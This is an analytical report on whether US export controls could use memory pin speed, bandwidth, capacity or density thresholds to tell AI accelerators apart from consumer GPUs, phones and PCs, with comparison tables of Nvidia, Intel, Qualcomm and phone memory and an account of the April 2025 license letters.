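Most GDDR7 on the market is the 28 Gb/s grade. In April 2026, TrendForce's *Micron Enters 3GB GDDR7 Race* reported that Micron was mass-producing 3 GB packages at 28 Gb/s and sending customers samples at 32 Gb/s. Manufacturers have announced faster parts, up to 36 Gb/s from Micron, 40 Gb/s from SK hynix and 42.5 Gb/s from Samsung, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron joins the 3GB GDDR7 party, introduces 36 Gbps modules for GPUs*. When Micron's 3 GB parts reached production, no Nvidia card used memory close to 40 Gb/s. AMD only began adding GDDR7 support to its Linux drivers in September 2026 (Shilov, *AMD begins to add GDDR7 support to its Linux GPU drivers*, 2026), so for now a GDDR7 cutoff would mostly affect Nvidia's products.

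The table compares eight of them. The figures for the RTX 5060, RTX 5070 and RTX 5090D v2 come from TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #GDDR7*. A dagger marks a value calculated from other published figures.

| Card | Sold for | Rated speed (Gb/s) | Speed in use (Gb/s) | Bus width (bits) | Packages | Bandwidth per package in use (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5080 | gaming | 32 | 30 | 256 | 8 | 120† |
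| RTX 5090 | gaming | 28 | 28 | 512 | 16 | 112† |
| RTX 5090D v2 (China) | gaming | 28 | 28 | 384 | 12† | 112† |
| RTX 5070 | gaming | 28 | 28 | 192 | 6† | 112† |
| RTX 5060 | gaming | 28 | 28 | 128 | 4† | 112† |
| RTX PRO 6000 Workstation Edition | workstations, AI | probably 28 | 28 | 512 | 32 | 56† |
| RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | data centers, AI | probably 28 | 25† | 512 | 32 | 50† |
| RTX PRO 5500 | workstations, AI | probably 28 | 25–28† | 416 | 28 | 50–52† |

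The fastest memory is on a gaming card, the RTX 5080. Its bus is half as wide as the RTX 5090's, and the faster memory makes up for a little of the difference. Cards with wide buses need fast memory less.

The data-center card's pin speed is at or near the bottom of the range. NVIDIA's data sheet (2025) gives the Server Edition of the RTX PRO 6000 a bandwidth of 1,597 GB/s, which is 25 Gb/s on each of its 512 connections. An early report, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 up close*, listed all three versions of the card at 28 Gb/s, but the manufacturer's figure is better evidence. The 1,792 GB/s in PNY's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Workstation Edition* applies to the workstation version. Heat may explain the server card's lower speed, because server cards usually have no fans and depend on the airflow through the server.

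The published figures for the RTX PRO 5500 are slightly inconsistent. *Nvidia built a 600 W workstation monster with 84 GB of memory* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports 28 packages and a 416-bit bus, but 28 packages working in pairs would fill 448 bits. *NVIDIA debuts RTX PRO 5500 Blackwell workstation GPU* (TweakTown, 2026) gives a bandwidth of 1.4 TB/s, which implies a pin speed of 27 Gb/s on the narrower bus or 25 Gb/s on the wider one. If Nvidia rounded down from 1,456 GB/s, the pin speed is 28 Gb/s on the 416-bit bus. In each case, the memory is no faster than that of an RTX 5060, the cheapest gaming card in the table.

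In a rule on finished cards, a cutoff of 30 Gb/s would cover only the RTX 5080 among these cards. A cutoff of 28 Gb/s would cover all five gaming cards and the Workstation Edition but miss the Server Edition, the version built for data centers. A cutoff of 25 Gb/s would cover them all.

A pin-speed cutoff on loose parts would also fail to separate professional cards from consumer devices. Micron's and Samsung's product lists start at 28 Gb/s, so the Server Edition probably contains 28 Gb/s parts that Nvidia runs below their rating. The RTX PRO 6000 also uses the same 3 GB parts as gaming laptops, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell RTX Pro with up to 96GB of VRAM*. Raising the cutoff to 32 Gb/s would restrict memory for the RTX 5080 but not for any of the three professional cards.

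Nvidia's shelved Rubin CPX might have been an exception, since SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* expected it to run GDDR7 at 32 Gb/s on a 512-bit bus. Even so, it would have needed only the memory grade already used on the RTX 5080. Early rumors put that gaming card's successor at 30 or 32 Gb/s, and it was reportedly ready by July 2026 but on hold until memory prices fell (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready, but stuck in limbo*).

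Designers can reduce a card's total bandwidth to comply with US export rules without lowering its pin speed. For the RTX 5090D v2, Nvidia narrowed the bus from 512 to 384 bits, which cut bandwidth by a quarter, to 1,344 GB/s, and kept the pin speed at 28 Gb/s.

### Pin speeds of LPDDR5X and LPDDR6

Flagship phones use faster LPDDR than the AI products whose speeds are known. Recent Snapdragon phones run LPDDR5X at about 10.6 Gb/s, compared with 9.6 Gb/s on Intel's D270. Nvidia's Vera, the server processor that accompanies its Rubin accelerators, has up to 1.2 TB/s of LPDDR5X bandwidth over 1,024 connections, which suggests that it also uses the 9.6 Gb/s grade. Qualcomm has not published the memory speed of its AI200, so that card could be an exception.

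| Product | Memory type | Pin speed (Gb/s) | Bus width (bits) | Bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone with Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6 | LPDDR6 | 10.7† | 96 | 113.8 |
| Phone with Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 | LPDDR5X | 10.6† | 64 | about 85 |
| Phone with Apple A20 Pro | LPDDR5X | 9.6† | 96 | about 115 |
| Intel GPU D270 | LPDDR5X | 9.6† | 1,280 | 1,500 |
| Nvidia Vera | LPDDR5X | 9.6† | 1,024 | 1,200 |

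A cutoff of 10 Gb/s would therefore cover two of the three phones and neither AI product. Lowering it to 9.6 Gb/s would cover the D270 and Vera, but also Apple's phones and some laptops. It would also do little to limit China's supply, because the Chinese memory maker CXMT already advertises LPDDR5X at 10.7 Gb/s. Zuhair's *The U.S. Moves Once Again to Ban Chinese Memory* includes a picture of a display advertising that speed.

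LPDDR6, the next generation, reached phones in 2026. Samsung completed the first validation of LPDDR6 with the Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6 in September (Farooqui, 2026, *Samsung validates faster LPDDR6 RAM for Galaxy S27 Ultra's Snapdragon chip*). LPDDR6 delivers about a third more bandwidth than the LPDDR5X in the previous Snapdragon, and nearly all of the gain comes from wider channels. It widens each of a phone's four memory channels from 16 to 24 bits (Hüber, *Smartphone-SoC*).

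The usual formula understates the pin speed of this LPDDR6 memory. Dividing 113.8 GB/s by 96 connections gives 9.5 Gb/s, but that bandwidth excludes the one-ninth of transfers used for error checking and other overhead. With those included, each connection runs at 10.7 Gb/s. A 10 Gb/s cutoff would cover this memory only if the overhead bits count, so the rule would have to specify whether they do.

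Phone makers may be slow to adopt LPDDR6. It reportedly costs about 20 percent more than LPDDR5X, and Hüber writes that most of them have skipped it so far. *The next Snapdragon flagship chip may take a weird step backward* (Gangwar, 2026) cites an anonymous tip that Qualcomm is dropping LPDDR6 from its next flagship chip. If the tip is right, phones with that chip would still use LPDDR5X at 10.6 Gb/s, which is faster than the memory in Intel's accelerator.

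### Bandwidth per package

A cutoff on bandwidth per package accounts for both pin speed and interface width, unlike a cutoff on pin speed alone. It easily separates HBM from other memory, since one HBM3E stack delivers 1,180 GB/s and a GDDR7 package at 32 Gb/s per pin delivers 128 GB/s. It works less well for separating types of memory that have less bandwidth than HBM.

An AI card in a clamshell layout gets less bandwidth from each package than a gaming card does. Each package on the RTX PRO 6000 Workstation Edition uses only 16 of its 32 connections, which gives 28 Gb/s × 16 ÷ 8 = 56 GB/s, half the figure for the RTX 5090. The Server Edition has slower memory and gets 50 GB/s per package. A limit of 100 GB/s per package on finished cards would cover gaming cards down to the RTX 5060 but miss all three professional cards in the GDDR7 table.

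The result is much the same for LPDDR. Each package on Intel's D270 supplies 77 GB/s, and the single package in a recent Snapdragon phone supplies 85 GB/s. If an LPDDR6 phone also has all its memory in one package, as phones normally do, that package would supply 114 GB/s. That is slightly more than each GDDR7 package on an RTX 5090 supplies, and about twice as much as each one on an RTX PRO 6000.

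Restricting products with *low* bandwidth per package instead would also cover consumer devices. PCs with AMD's Ryzen AI Max+ 395 usually get only 32 GB/s from each package, and older and cheaper phones are in the same range.

A rule on memory packages sold on their own has to use rated bandwidth, which is the same, 112 GB/s, for the GDDR7 in an RTX 5090 and in an RTX PRO 6000. A maker could also lower the figure by dividing a package's contents among several packages. BIS rejected a per-stack limit for HBM because of the same problem. The 64 connections of an LPDDR5X package can be split between two packages of 32, each with half the bandwidth. Samsung's GDDR7 could be split in a similar way. TechInsights' *Samsung 8Gb GDDR7 K4V80165ZC Floorplan Analysis* (2025) found two dies in the 2 GB part, and each presumably serves half of the connections. Each die would supply 56 GB/s if sold in its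 own package. The processor would need no change, but the board would need room for more packages.

### Slower memory on a wider bus

A pin-speed cutoff may not be useful, because AI hardware designers can use slower memory and give the processor more connections to it. Apple's A20 Pro does this on a small scale. Its memory is about 10 percent slower per connection than the memory in last year's Snapdragon, but its 96-bit bus gives it about 36 percent more bandwidth.

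Micron's GDDR7 brochure describes a card with twelve packages running at 32 Gb/s per pin on a 384-bit bus, for 1,536 GB/s. If a 20 Gb/s cutoff ruled out all GDDR7, a designer could still get the same bandwidth by doubling the bus width and using GDDR6 at 16 Gb/s, the speed on Moore Threads' training card. Intel's D270 also reaches 1,536 GB/s before rounding, with LPDDR5X at less than a third of the GDDR7 speed.

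| Memory | Pin speed (Gb/s) | Bus width (bits) | Packages | Total package area (mm²) | Memory power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR7 | 32 | 384 | 12 | 2,016 | 55 |
| GDDR6 | 16 | 768 | 24 | 4,032 | 80 |
| LPDDR5X (Intel D270) | 9.6 | 1,280 | 20 | about 3,500 | unknown |

The power figures are Micron's energy ratings, 4.5 picojoules per bit for GDDR7 and 6.5 for GDDR6, multiplied by the 12.3 trillion bits that each design moves per second. GDDR6 uses about 25 watts more, which is about 4 percent of the 600 watts that an RTX PRO 6000 can draw. The extra power is due to GDDR6 being an older technology, and LPDDR5X may not need it.

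Board area is not much of an obstacle either. The GDDR6 design needs 24 packages, and Nvidia already fits 32 of the same size on the RTX PRO 6000. The wiring would be harder because Nvidia's packages share connections and these 24 would not, so the board would probably need more layers.

The most serious drawback is the number of memory controllers the processor needs. The RTX 5080's chip has eight 32-bit controllers for its 256-bit bus, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5080 Founders Edition Review With Copious Benchmarks*. With controllers of the same width, the GDDR7 design needs 12 and the GDDR6 design needs 24, which is 50% more than the RTX 5090 uses. Controllers take up area that could otherwise hold computing circuits, and they have to sit near the edge of the chip, where space is short. Chip makers rarely publish controller sizes, so it is hard to estimate how much computing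 power a designer would give up. A 768-bit GDDR6 bus might be impractical on a single chip.

LPDDR5X avoids much of this problem because its slower connections need smaller circuits. Intel fitted 1,280 of these connections on one processor. No cutoff forced it to use LPDDR5X, which also offers more capacity for the money. The twelve GDDR7 packages would hold 36 GB at 3 GB each, while the D270 has 160 GB. A pin-speed limit between 10 and 28 Gb/s could therefore push designers toward cards that run large models better than the cards it blocks.

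### Speed grades as evidence

Nothing in a memory package stops a controller from running it faster than its rating, and owners of gaming cards do this routinely. Nvidia prevents overclocking programs from raising the memory setting on its RTX 50 cards by more than 3,000 MHz, according to Wccftech's *Teclab Bypasses NVIDIA RTX 50 Memory Clock Limit*. This limits a card that normally runs at 28 Gb/s to 34 Gb/s. W1zzard, TechPowerUp's reviewer, reached that speed on every card he had reviewed and found the memory still stable. Packages from SK hynix did the same on an RTX 5070 Ti, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix GDDR7 modules hit 34 Gbps on the RTX 5070 Ti*.

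The overclocking group Teclab exceeded 36 Gb/s on an RTX 5070 Ti with the lock bypassed. In September 2026, another owner of the same model reached 39 Gb/s, according to TweakTown's *GDDR7 overclocked to a whopping 39Gbps through mvolt+* (2026).

These overclocking results overstate what a data center could rely on. Enthusiasts publish their successes more often than their failures, and their tests are short. GDDR7 also detects transfer errors, so a card can seem stable while it resends data. Some of the packages may have been rated above 28 Gb/s, like those on the RTX 5080. Still, 34 Gb/s is 21 percent above the normal speed of these cards, while the 32 Gb/s grade is only 14 percent faster than the 28 Gb/s grade. The margin in ordinary parts seems to be larger than the gap between the two grades, which a cutoff between them would rely on.

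A memory maker could get around a cutoff on rated pin speed without lying. If a rule restricted loose GDDR7 rated above 30 Gb/s, the maker could sell its whole output as the 28 Gb/s grade, because every package that passes at 32 Gb/s also passes at 28. The buyer would then have to identify the faster packages, either by testing them before assembly or by rejecting finished cards that fail. That adds cost, but a buyer of memory for AI cards may be willing to pay it.

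Resellers are a further problem. Fusion Worldwide lists 50,000 loose packages of Samsung's 28 Gb/s grade, and TechPowerUp reported that a Chinese retailer was selling single 3 GB Samsung packages for about $10. After a part passes through several distributors, its printed marking may be the only evidence of its grade, and counterfeiters have long known how to grind off a marking and print another.

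### Laboratory tests of loose parts

A laboratory can check most of what a part number states, but not the speed grade. Opening a package shows how many dies it contains, how much data they hold and which production process the maker used. TechInsights' *Samsung K4VOF165ZC D1b 12 Gb GDDR7 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* found two 12-gigabit dies in a 3 GB package marked SC28. The 2 GB package with the same marking has 8-gigabit dies from an older process, so physically different products can share a grade. The part numbers of Samsung's 28, 32 and 36 Gb/s versions of the 3 GB part differ only in the suffix, so these versions probably contain the same dies and would look the same under a microscope.

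Measuring the speed requires an electrical test, in which a laboratory puts the package in a socket, sends data through it at increasing rates and counts the errors. The result depends on the voltage, the temperature, the length of the test and the number of errors allowed. Samsung notes that its specifications reflect internal tests and vary with the customer's system. A rule would have to specify all of these conditions, or the exporter's laboratory and the government's could get valid but different results from the same package. A poor socket can also make good memory fail, so a pass at 34 Gb/s is stronger evidence than a failure.

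Testing every package in a large shipment would be slow, but an inspector can test a random sample to limit how many fast packages the shipment is likely to contain. If 59 packages from a shipment of 50,000 all fail above the cutoff, the inspector can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the shipment would work above it, because 0.95 to the 59th power is just under 0.05. That still allows almost 2,500 fast packages, enough for 78 cards with 32 packages each. Lowering the limit to 1 percent requires a sample of 299, all of which must fail.

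A sample that passes is harder to deal with because, judging by the overclocking results, many honestly labeled 28 Gb/s packages would run at 32 Gb/s or more in a short test. A rule based on tested speed would therefore restrict ordinary gaming-card memory. Under a rule based on rated speed, the test result would not show a violation, since the maker promised only that the part would run at 28 Gb/s.

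## Cutoffs on memory capacity

Capacity is easier to check than speed. A laboratory can fill a package with data and read it back, and the result does not depend on the temperature or the length of the test. Capacity has also become more important for AI with the spread of mixture-of-experts models. Drafters would still have to choose whether the limit applies to a die, a package, a module or a finished device.

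| Where the limit applies | Consumer products | AI hardware |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR7 die | 12 Gb (gaming laptop) | 12 Gb (RTX PRO 6000) |
| GDDR7 package | 3 GB (gaming laptop) | 3 GB (RTX PRO 6000) |
| Card with GDDR7 | 32 GB (RTX 5090) | 96 GB (RTX PRO 6000) |
| LPDDR5X die | 16 Gb (phone) | 32 Gb (server module) |
| LPDDR5X package | 24 GB (phone); 32 GB offered for phones and laptops | 8 GB (Intel D270); 64 GB (server module) |
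| LPDDR5X module | 64 GB (laptop) | 256 GB (server) |
| Finished device with LPDDR5X | 512 GB (Mac Studio) | 160 GB (Intel D270); 768 GB (Qualcomm AI200) |

Each die in Samsung's 3 GB GDDR7 package holds less memory than a memory die in a phone, so a limit on die capacity low enough to cover any of Nvidia's cards would also cover phones.

### Two GDDR7 cards with the same bus

The RTX 5090 fills its 512-bit bus with sixteen packages of 2 GB, for a total of 32 GB. The RTX PRO 6000 has 96 GB on a bus of the same width because Nvidia used 3 GB packages, which raise the capacity by half, and a clamshell layout, which doubles the number of packages.

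| Layout on a 512-bit bus | With 2 GB packages | With 3 GB packages |
|---|---|---|
| One side, 16 packages | 32 GB (RTX 5090) | 48 GB |
| Clamshell, 32 packages | 64 GB | 96 GB (RTX PRO 6000) |

Neither change requires a part used only in AI cards. Some gaming laptops use the same 3 GB packages. Desktop gaming cards have mostly stayed with 2 GB packages, but the delayed RTX 50 Super cards were expected to use 3 GB packages. The clamshell layout is part of the board design, so a rule on loose memory cannot restrict it.

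If a government restricted 3 GB packages anyway, a designer could use 2 GB ones and still fit 64 GB on this bus. Nvidia already sells a professional card built with 2 GB packages, the 48 GB version of the RTX PRO 5000, which has 24 of them on a 384-bit bus in a clamshell layout. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 70 GB at one byte per weight, so it would fit on the 96 GB card but not on a 64 GB one. At four bits per weight it takes up 35 GB and would fit on both, though it is slightly too large for an RTX 5090.

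A capacity limit on finished cards works much better. Any cutoff between 32 and 84 GB would separate today's gaming cards from the RTX PRO 6000, its cut-down Chinese version and the RTX PRO 5500, which none of the limits on pin speed or bandwidth per package could do.

Cards with 48 GB are the difficult cases. A 40 GB limit would also cover the smaller RTX PRO 5000 and Moore Threads' MTT S4000, which both have 48 GB. But it would cover any gaming card with the RTX 5090's layout and 3 GB packages, which would have the same capacity. To exempt that card, the rule would have to restrict only cards with more than 48 GB, and it would then miss the other two. Either limit would also cover the RTX PRO 6000, which film studios and engineering firms buy for graphics work. These buyers are not consumers, but their work has little to do with the purpose of the rule.

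A buyer could also get around the limit by combining several cards with less memory. Three RTX 5090s together have 96 GB and three times the memory bandwidth of one RTX PRO 6000. The cards would have to exchange data through slow expansion slots, but many buyers would accept that for inference with a moderately sized model.

Empty memory positions could also undermine a capacity cutoff. The RTX 6000D that Club386 described has four, and a maker could go further and ship a card with half its positions empty, for someone else to fill after export. The added memory would not work if the maker had permanently disabled the matching memory controllers in the processor, but an inspector could not tell whether they were disabled by looking at the board. A rule on finished cards would work better if it counted the most memory that the board and processor can support.

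### Gaming cards rebuilt with extra memory

Repair shops, mainly in China, have been adding memory to gaming cards for several years, using the same two methods as Nvidia. On the RTX 2080 Ti, released in 2018, they replaced eleven 1 GB packages with 2 GB ones, which raised its memory from 11 to 22 GB. For the RTX 4090, they moved the processor to a new board with memory on both sides, which raised its memory from 24 to 48 GB without larger packages. Buyers have tested both versions and run AI models on them, so there is little doubt that both methods work. Nobody has published a reliable count of the modified cards.

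The evidence for the RTX 5090 is weaker. The reported versions have 80 GB and 128 GB of memory. A board with sixteen 2 GB packages on one side and sixteen 3 GB packages on the other would hold 80 GB, although mixing sizes is unusual. A 128 GB board would need 32 packages of 4 GB each, and no memory maker was selling GDDR7 packages of that size when the reports appeared. The 128 GB card may have been a prototype with sample parts, or the figure may be wrong.

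Memory for a 64 GB version would be easier to get. That version needs 32 packages of 2 GB, and the card being rebuilt already has 16. A second RTX 5090 with a broken processor could provide the other 16. Each card has 32 GB, so both would have been under a 40 GB limit when they were exported, and no additional memory would have crossed a border.

Rebuilding a card with more memory costs money, voids the warranty, and requires modified firmware for the card to recognize the extra memory. A large cloud company would probably not want thousands of such cards, but smaller AI companies and universities might want them, especially where the official 96 GB card is banned or expensive. A capacity limit on finished cards would therefore work best against large buyers, who want new hardware with a manufacturer's support.

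### LPDDR5X packages in phones and servers

Phone memory packages already have large capacities. In 2023 SK hynix began supplying the phone maker Oppo with a 24 GB package made of twelve 16 Gb dies, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Mass-produces World's Highest Capacity LPDDR5X DRAM*. SK hynix also suggested using the package in PCs and servers (Shilov, 2023, *SK Hynix Launches 24GB LPDDR5X-8500 Stacks for Smartphones, PCs, and HPC*). A year later Samsung announced packages of up to 32 GB for phones and laptops (Shilov, 2024, *Samsung Unveils 10.7Gbps LPDDR5X Memory*). Most flagship phones have 12 or 16 GB, so these sizes are at the top of the consumer range.

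Server packages have higher capacities, and the largest are on SOCAMM2, a small removable module that puts LPDDR5X beside the main processors of AI servers. HotHardware's *Micron Unveils First-Ever 256GB LPDDR5X SOCAMM2 For Huge Memory Capacity Gains* describes a module with four 64 GB packages, each a stack of sixteen 32 Gb dies. The previous module held 192 GB, which is 48 GB per package if it also had four packages.

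A limit of 32 GB per package would cover both of these modules and, as far as is known, no phone or laptop. It would also be easy to enforce, because a maker cannot sell a 64 GB package as a 32 GB one without disabling half of its memory. The rule would only need to count disabled memory too, since a buyer might know how to turn it back on.

The limit would restrict less than it seems to, though, because SOCAMM2 memory serves the server's main processor, while the AI accelerators beside it usually have their own HBM. The extra memory is useful for storing long conversations. A system with eight 256 GB modules has 2 TB, and Micron, which makes the modules, claims that at a context of 500,000 tokens it starts answering 2.3 times as fast as a system with 1.5 TB. Micron chose that task to show the product at its best. With 32 GB packages, each module would hold 128 GB and the system 1 TB. Long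 conversations would slow down most, and much other work would probably slow down very little.

A limit on modules instead of packages would also separate today's products, since removable LPDDR5X modules for laptops hold up to 64 GB. But a module is a simple circuit board, and a company that could import the packages could assemble it locally. An importer could also get around a limit on finished servers by replacing their modules with larger ones, as HotHardware expects many operators to do in their existing servers. The server modules are also used outside data centers, in Dell's Pro Max GB300 desktop workstation.

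Restricting dies above 16 Gb would have about the same effect as the 32 GB package limit, because a stack of sixteen 16 Gb dies holds 32 GB. The die limit would be less likely to last, however, because phone makers have a reason to use denser dies. They can build a 16 GB package from four 32 Gb dies instead of eight 16 Gb dies, which makes the stack thinner.

### Many small packages on one accelerator

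The limit on capacity per package does not cover Intel's D270, the accelerator that uses LPDDR5X as its only memory, because the card reaches 160 GB with twenty 8 GB packages. Leaked photographs of the board, published by Tom's Hardware, show places for twelve packages on the front and eight on the back.

Many flagship phones use 16 GB LPDDR5X packages, and SK hynix had been selling 24 GB ones for about three years when the article with the photographs called 8 GB the largest on the market. Tom's Hardware's *Intel details long-awaited Crescent Island AI GPU at Computex* (2026) points out that Samsung also sells 24 GB packages, so Intel's partners can already buy the parts for the 480 GB version. A server with eight of these cards would have 3.8 TB of memory, all of which could come from packages designed for phones.

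The small packages follow from the card's wide bus, which needs many of them:

card capacity (GB) = bus width (bits) ÷ 64 × capacity per package (GB)

A phone's 64-bit bus holds one package and the D270's holds twenty, so any per-package limit allows the accelerator twenty times as much memory as the phone. The limit would have to be under 4.8 GB to keep the D270 below 96 GB, the capacity of Nvidia's card, and a limit that low would cover nearly every new flagship phone. The 32 GB limit would allow the D270 up to 640 GB, if its processor could address that much.

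Qualcomm's AI200 could probably comply as well. The company has not said how many packages its 768 GB card contains, but 32 packages of 24 GB would be enough. A card with fewer, larger packages would be harder to redesign, because adding packages requires more board space and more connections to the processor. Designers who want both capacity and bandwidth from LPDDR5X already have a reason to use many packages.

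### Computers with 128 GB or more

Gaming cards that use GDDR7 have much less memory than AI cards that use it, but there is no such gap between consumer computers and accelerators that use LPDDR5X. In many newer PCs, the main processor and graphics processor share one pool of memory, and buyers use the larger pools to run AI models at home.

Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra has up to 128 GB of LPDDR5X, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Surface Laptop Ultra wields Nvidia's RTX Spark superchip*. Microsoft markets the laptop for gaming and video editing as well as local AI, and sells it with at least 32 GB (Microsoft's *Surface Laptop Ultra* page). Prices start at about $2,600 (TechSpot's *Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra starts at $2,600, running Nvidia's RTX Spark chip* (2026)), though the 128 GB version presumably costs much more.

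AMD's Ryzen AI Max PRO 400 chips support 192 GB of memory. They use 24 GB packages and can assign 160 GB to the graphics processor, according to ServeTheHome's *AMD Reveals Ryzen AI Max Pro 400 Series*. Intel's D270 has the same 160 GB capacity. AMD launched the chips in its business line, so they are not clearly consumer products. In *AMD Ryzen AI Max 400*, HotHardware expected the consumer versions to be identical, but AMD had said only that they were coming soon. AMD also planned to sell its small developer computer, which uses the previous chip, through the American electronics chain Micro Center, so the business and consumer markets are hard to separate.

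The largest shared pool is in Apple's Mac Studio, a desktop computer that has up to 512 GB with the M5 Ultra chip (Apple's *Mac Studio*). Few households will buy that version. It costs at least $22,299, including $15,500 for the memory upgrade, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. The M5 Max version, with up to 128 GB, is closer to an ordinary professional computer.

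| Limit on a finished device | Consumer and business computers covered | AI cards missed |
|---|---|---|
| More than 90 GB | Surface, AMD and Apple computers with 128 GB or more | RTX 6000D, RTX PRO 5500, MTT S4000 |
| More than 150 GB | AMD's 192 GB computers, Mac Studio with 512 GB | all of the above, RTX PRO 6000 |
| More than 200 GB | Mac Studio with 512 GB | all of the above, Intel's 160 GB D270 |
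| More than 512 GB | none of these | all of the above, partners' 480 GB D270 |

The 200 GB limit does not cover the card that Intel sells under its own name, and the highest limit covers only Qualcomm's AI200. A drafter could set one limit for GDDR7 cards and a much higher one for LPDDR5X, but the higher limit would still have the overlaps shown in the table.

Shared memory also makes the count uncertain. AMD's 192 GB chip could count as having 192 GB or 160 GB, depending on whether the rule includes memory set aside for the main processor. Counting only the graphics share would be risky, because users can change it in the settings. Counting all the memory would cover ordinary desktop PCs, many of which have sockets for up to 256 GB of removable memory. Their graphics processors can also use part of that memory, though very slowly.

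A capacity limit does not account for that difference in speed. The Surface has four-fifths of the D270's capacity but only a fifth of its bandwidth. If each ran a dense model that filled its own memory, the Surface would produce about two tokens a second for one user and the D270 about nine.

### The "advanced-node" definition of DRAM

US law already has a threshold for how much data DRAM can store per square millimeter, but uses it to decide whether a memory factory counts as advanced. Exporters need a license to send certain equipment and supplies to an advanced factory in China, whatever kind of memory it makes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) describes these controls as an attempt to affect advanced production without disrupting commercial supply chains.

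Until December 2024, the test for DRAM was a half-pitch limit of 18 nanometers. Half-pitch is half the distance between neighboring lines in the grid of memory cells. *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024) explains that factories could store much more data per square millimeter without reaching that limit, by using more compact cells or stacking DRAM in three dimensions. BIS replaced the half-pitch test with two others, either of which was sufficient: a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometers, or more than 0.288 gigabits stored per square millimeter.

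The cell-area limit is close to the old half-pitch limit converted to an area. In the usual layout, a DRAM cell takes up six squares whose sides equal the half-pitch. At 18 nanometers, that is 6 × 18² = 1,944 square nanometers, or about 0.0019 square micrometers. A cell that takes up only four squares at a half-pitch of 20 nanometers would measure 1,600 square nanometers, so it falls under the new limit even though the old one would not have covered it.

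BIS changed the figures again in January 2025, in the due-diligence rule that also amended entry 3A090. It raised the cell-area limit to 0.0026 square micrometers and lowered the storage-density limit to 0.20 gigabits per square millimeter, so that both covered older processes. It also added a third test, for dies with more than 3,000 of the vertical wires that connect the layers of an HBM stack.

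TechInsights measured a 16 Gb die from the Chinese memory maker CXMT at about 67 square millimeters, or 0.24 gigabits per square millimeter, which is below the December limit but above the January one. The die came from a DDR5 memory stick for desktop PCs, so the amendment's stricter definition covers a process that makes ordinary consumer memory.

This result makes sense for a rule about factories, because a factory that can make dense memory for desktops can use much the same process for server memory, and later perhaps for HBM. In a rule about memory sales, the same cutoff would cover the wrong products. Phone makers want the newest processes because smaller cells save space and power, while AI accelerators work well with older memory, such as the GDDR6 on Moore Threads' card.

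Graphics memory would also be less likely than phone memory to meet the storage test. A GDDR7 die uses more of its area for the circuits that run its fast connections, so it stores less per square millimeter than an LPDDR5X die with cells of the same size. Of the three tests, only the one for vertical wires is specific to a type of memory, and GDDR7 and LPDDR5X dies normally have none of these wires.

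## Limits on the total memory bandwidth of a finished chip or card

A government can also regulate processors with memory attached instead of memory sold separately. The natural measure is total DRAM bandwidth, the combined bandwidth between one processor and all the DRAM it uses. Enlarging packages, splitting them, or putting slower memory on a wider bus gets around limits on individual memory parts but does not lower total DRAM bandwidth.

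The United States has used total DRAM bandwidth as a threshold twice, in private letters to chip makers in April 2025 and in a published rule in January 2026. The letters are the more useful test, because their limit fell in the middle of Nvidia's range of GDDR7 cards, and Nvidia cut down two of those cards to get under it.

### The April 2025 license letters

Until then, US limits on finished chips depended mainly on computing power. Nvidia's H20, an accelerator with HBM, stayed under those limits and sold in large numbers in China. It has far less computing power than the H100, which US rules already kept out of China, but more memory and more bandwidth (4 TB/s compared with 3.4 TB/s). Somala writes in *Ban the H20* that the H20's peak token output is 20 percent higher than the H100's for some inference work.

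On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, as NVIDIA reported in a filing to US securities regulators. Taken literally, that would have meant 4 TB/s of memory bandwidth. The limits that Intel gave its own clients a few days later were much lower. According to TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China*, which relays press reports, a chip needed a license if it reached any one of three figures:

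- 1,400 GB/s of DRAM bandwidth
- 1,100 GB/s of input-output bandwidth, which is the traffic between the chip and everything other than its memory
- 1,700 GB/s for the two combined

Only the first figure matters for Nvidia's GDDR7 cards. They connect to other chips mainly through a PCIe 5.0 slot, which carries about 128 GB/s in both directions combined, so a card with 1,399 GB/s of DRAM bandwidth would total about 1,527 GB/s. The combined limit is aimed at accelerators with fast links to each other. Without it, a chip could stay just under both of the other limits and still reach nearly 2,500 GB/s in total.

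BIS did not publish these figures. Miller & Chevalier's *Key Takeaways from New BIS Restrictions on AI Chips to China* concluded that BIS had sent "is informed" letters. Such a letter privately warns one company that its exports carry an unacceptable risk, and thereby requires that company to get a license. These letters let BIS act quickly, but nobody else can look up the limit.

As a result, press reports conflicted. In May 2025, heise online's *Cat and mouse* repeated reports that Nvidia's next card for China would have 1.7 to 1.8 TB/s, well above the limit Intel had described. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly preparing RTX 6000D for Chinese market* listed the same card's memory as having 1,100 GB/s of "bidirectional bandwidth". Makers usually count both directions for links between chips, not for memory, and 1,100 GB/s is the reported input-output limit, so that article probably confused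 memory bandwidth with input-output bandwidth.

The letters led Nvidia to expect a charge of $5.5 billion, and it later recorded $4.5 billion for unsold H20s and purchase commitments (NVIDIA (2025)). AMD expected to lose up to $800 million on its MI308. The government could still approve sales under the license requirement, and in July 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again.

### The RTX 5090D and its replacement

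The limit also affected a gaming card. Nvidia had launched the RTX 5090D in China in January 2025 as a substitute for the RTX 5090, with the same memory and number of cores but 29 percent less AI performance. The size of that cut follows from the TPP limit of 4,800. Nvidia advertised 2,375 trillion AI operations a second for the RTX 5090D, a figure that counts 4-bit operations and doubles them, assuming the chip can skip half the work. Halving that figure and multiplying by four bits gives a TPP of 4,750. The same calculation gives 6,704 for the RTX 5090.

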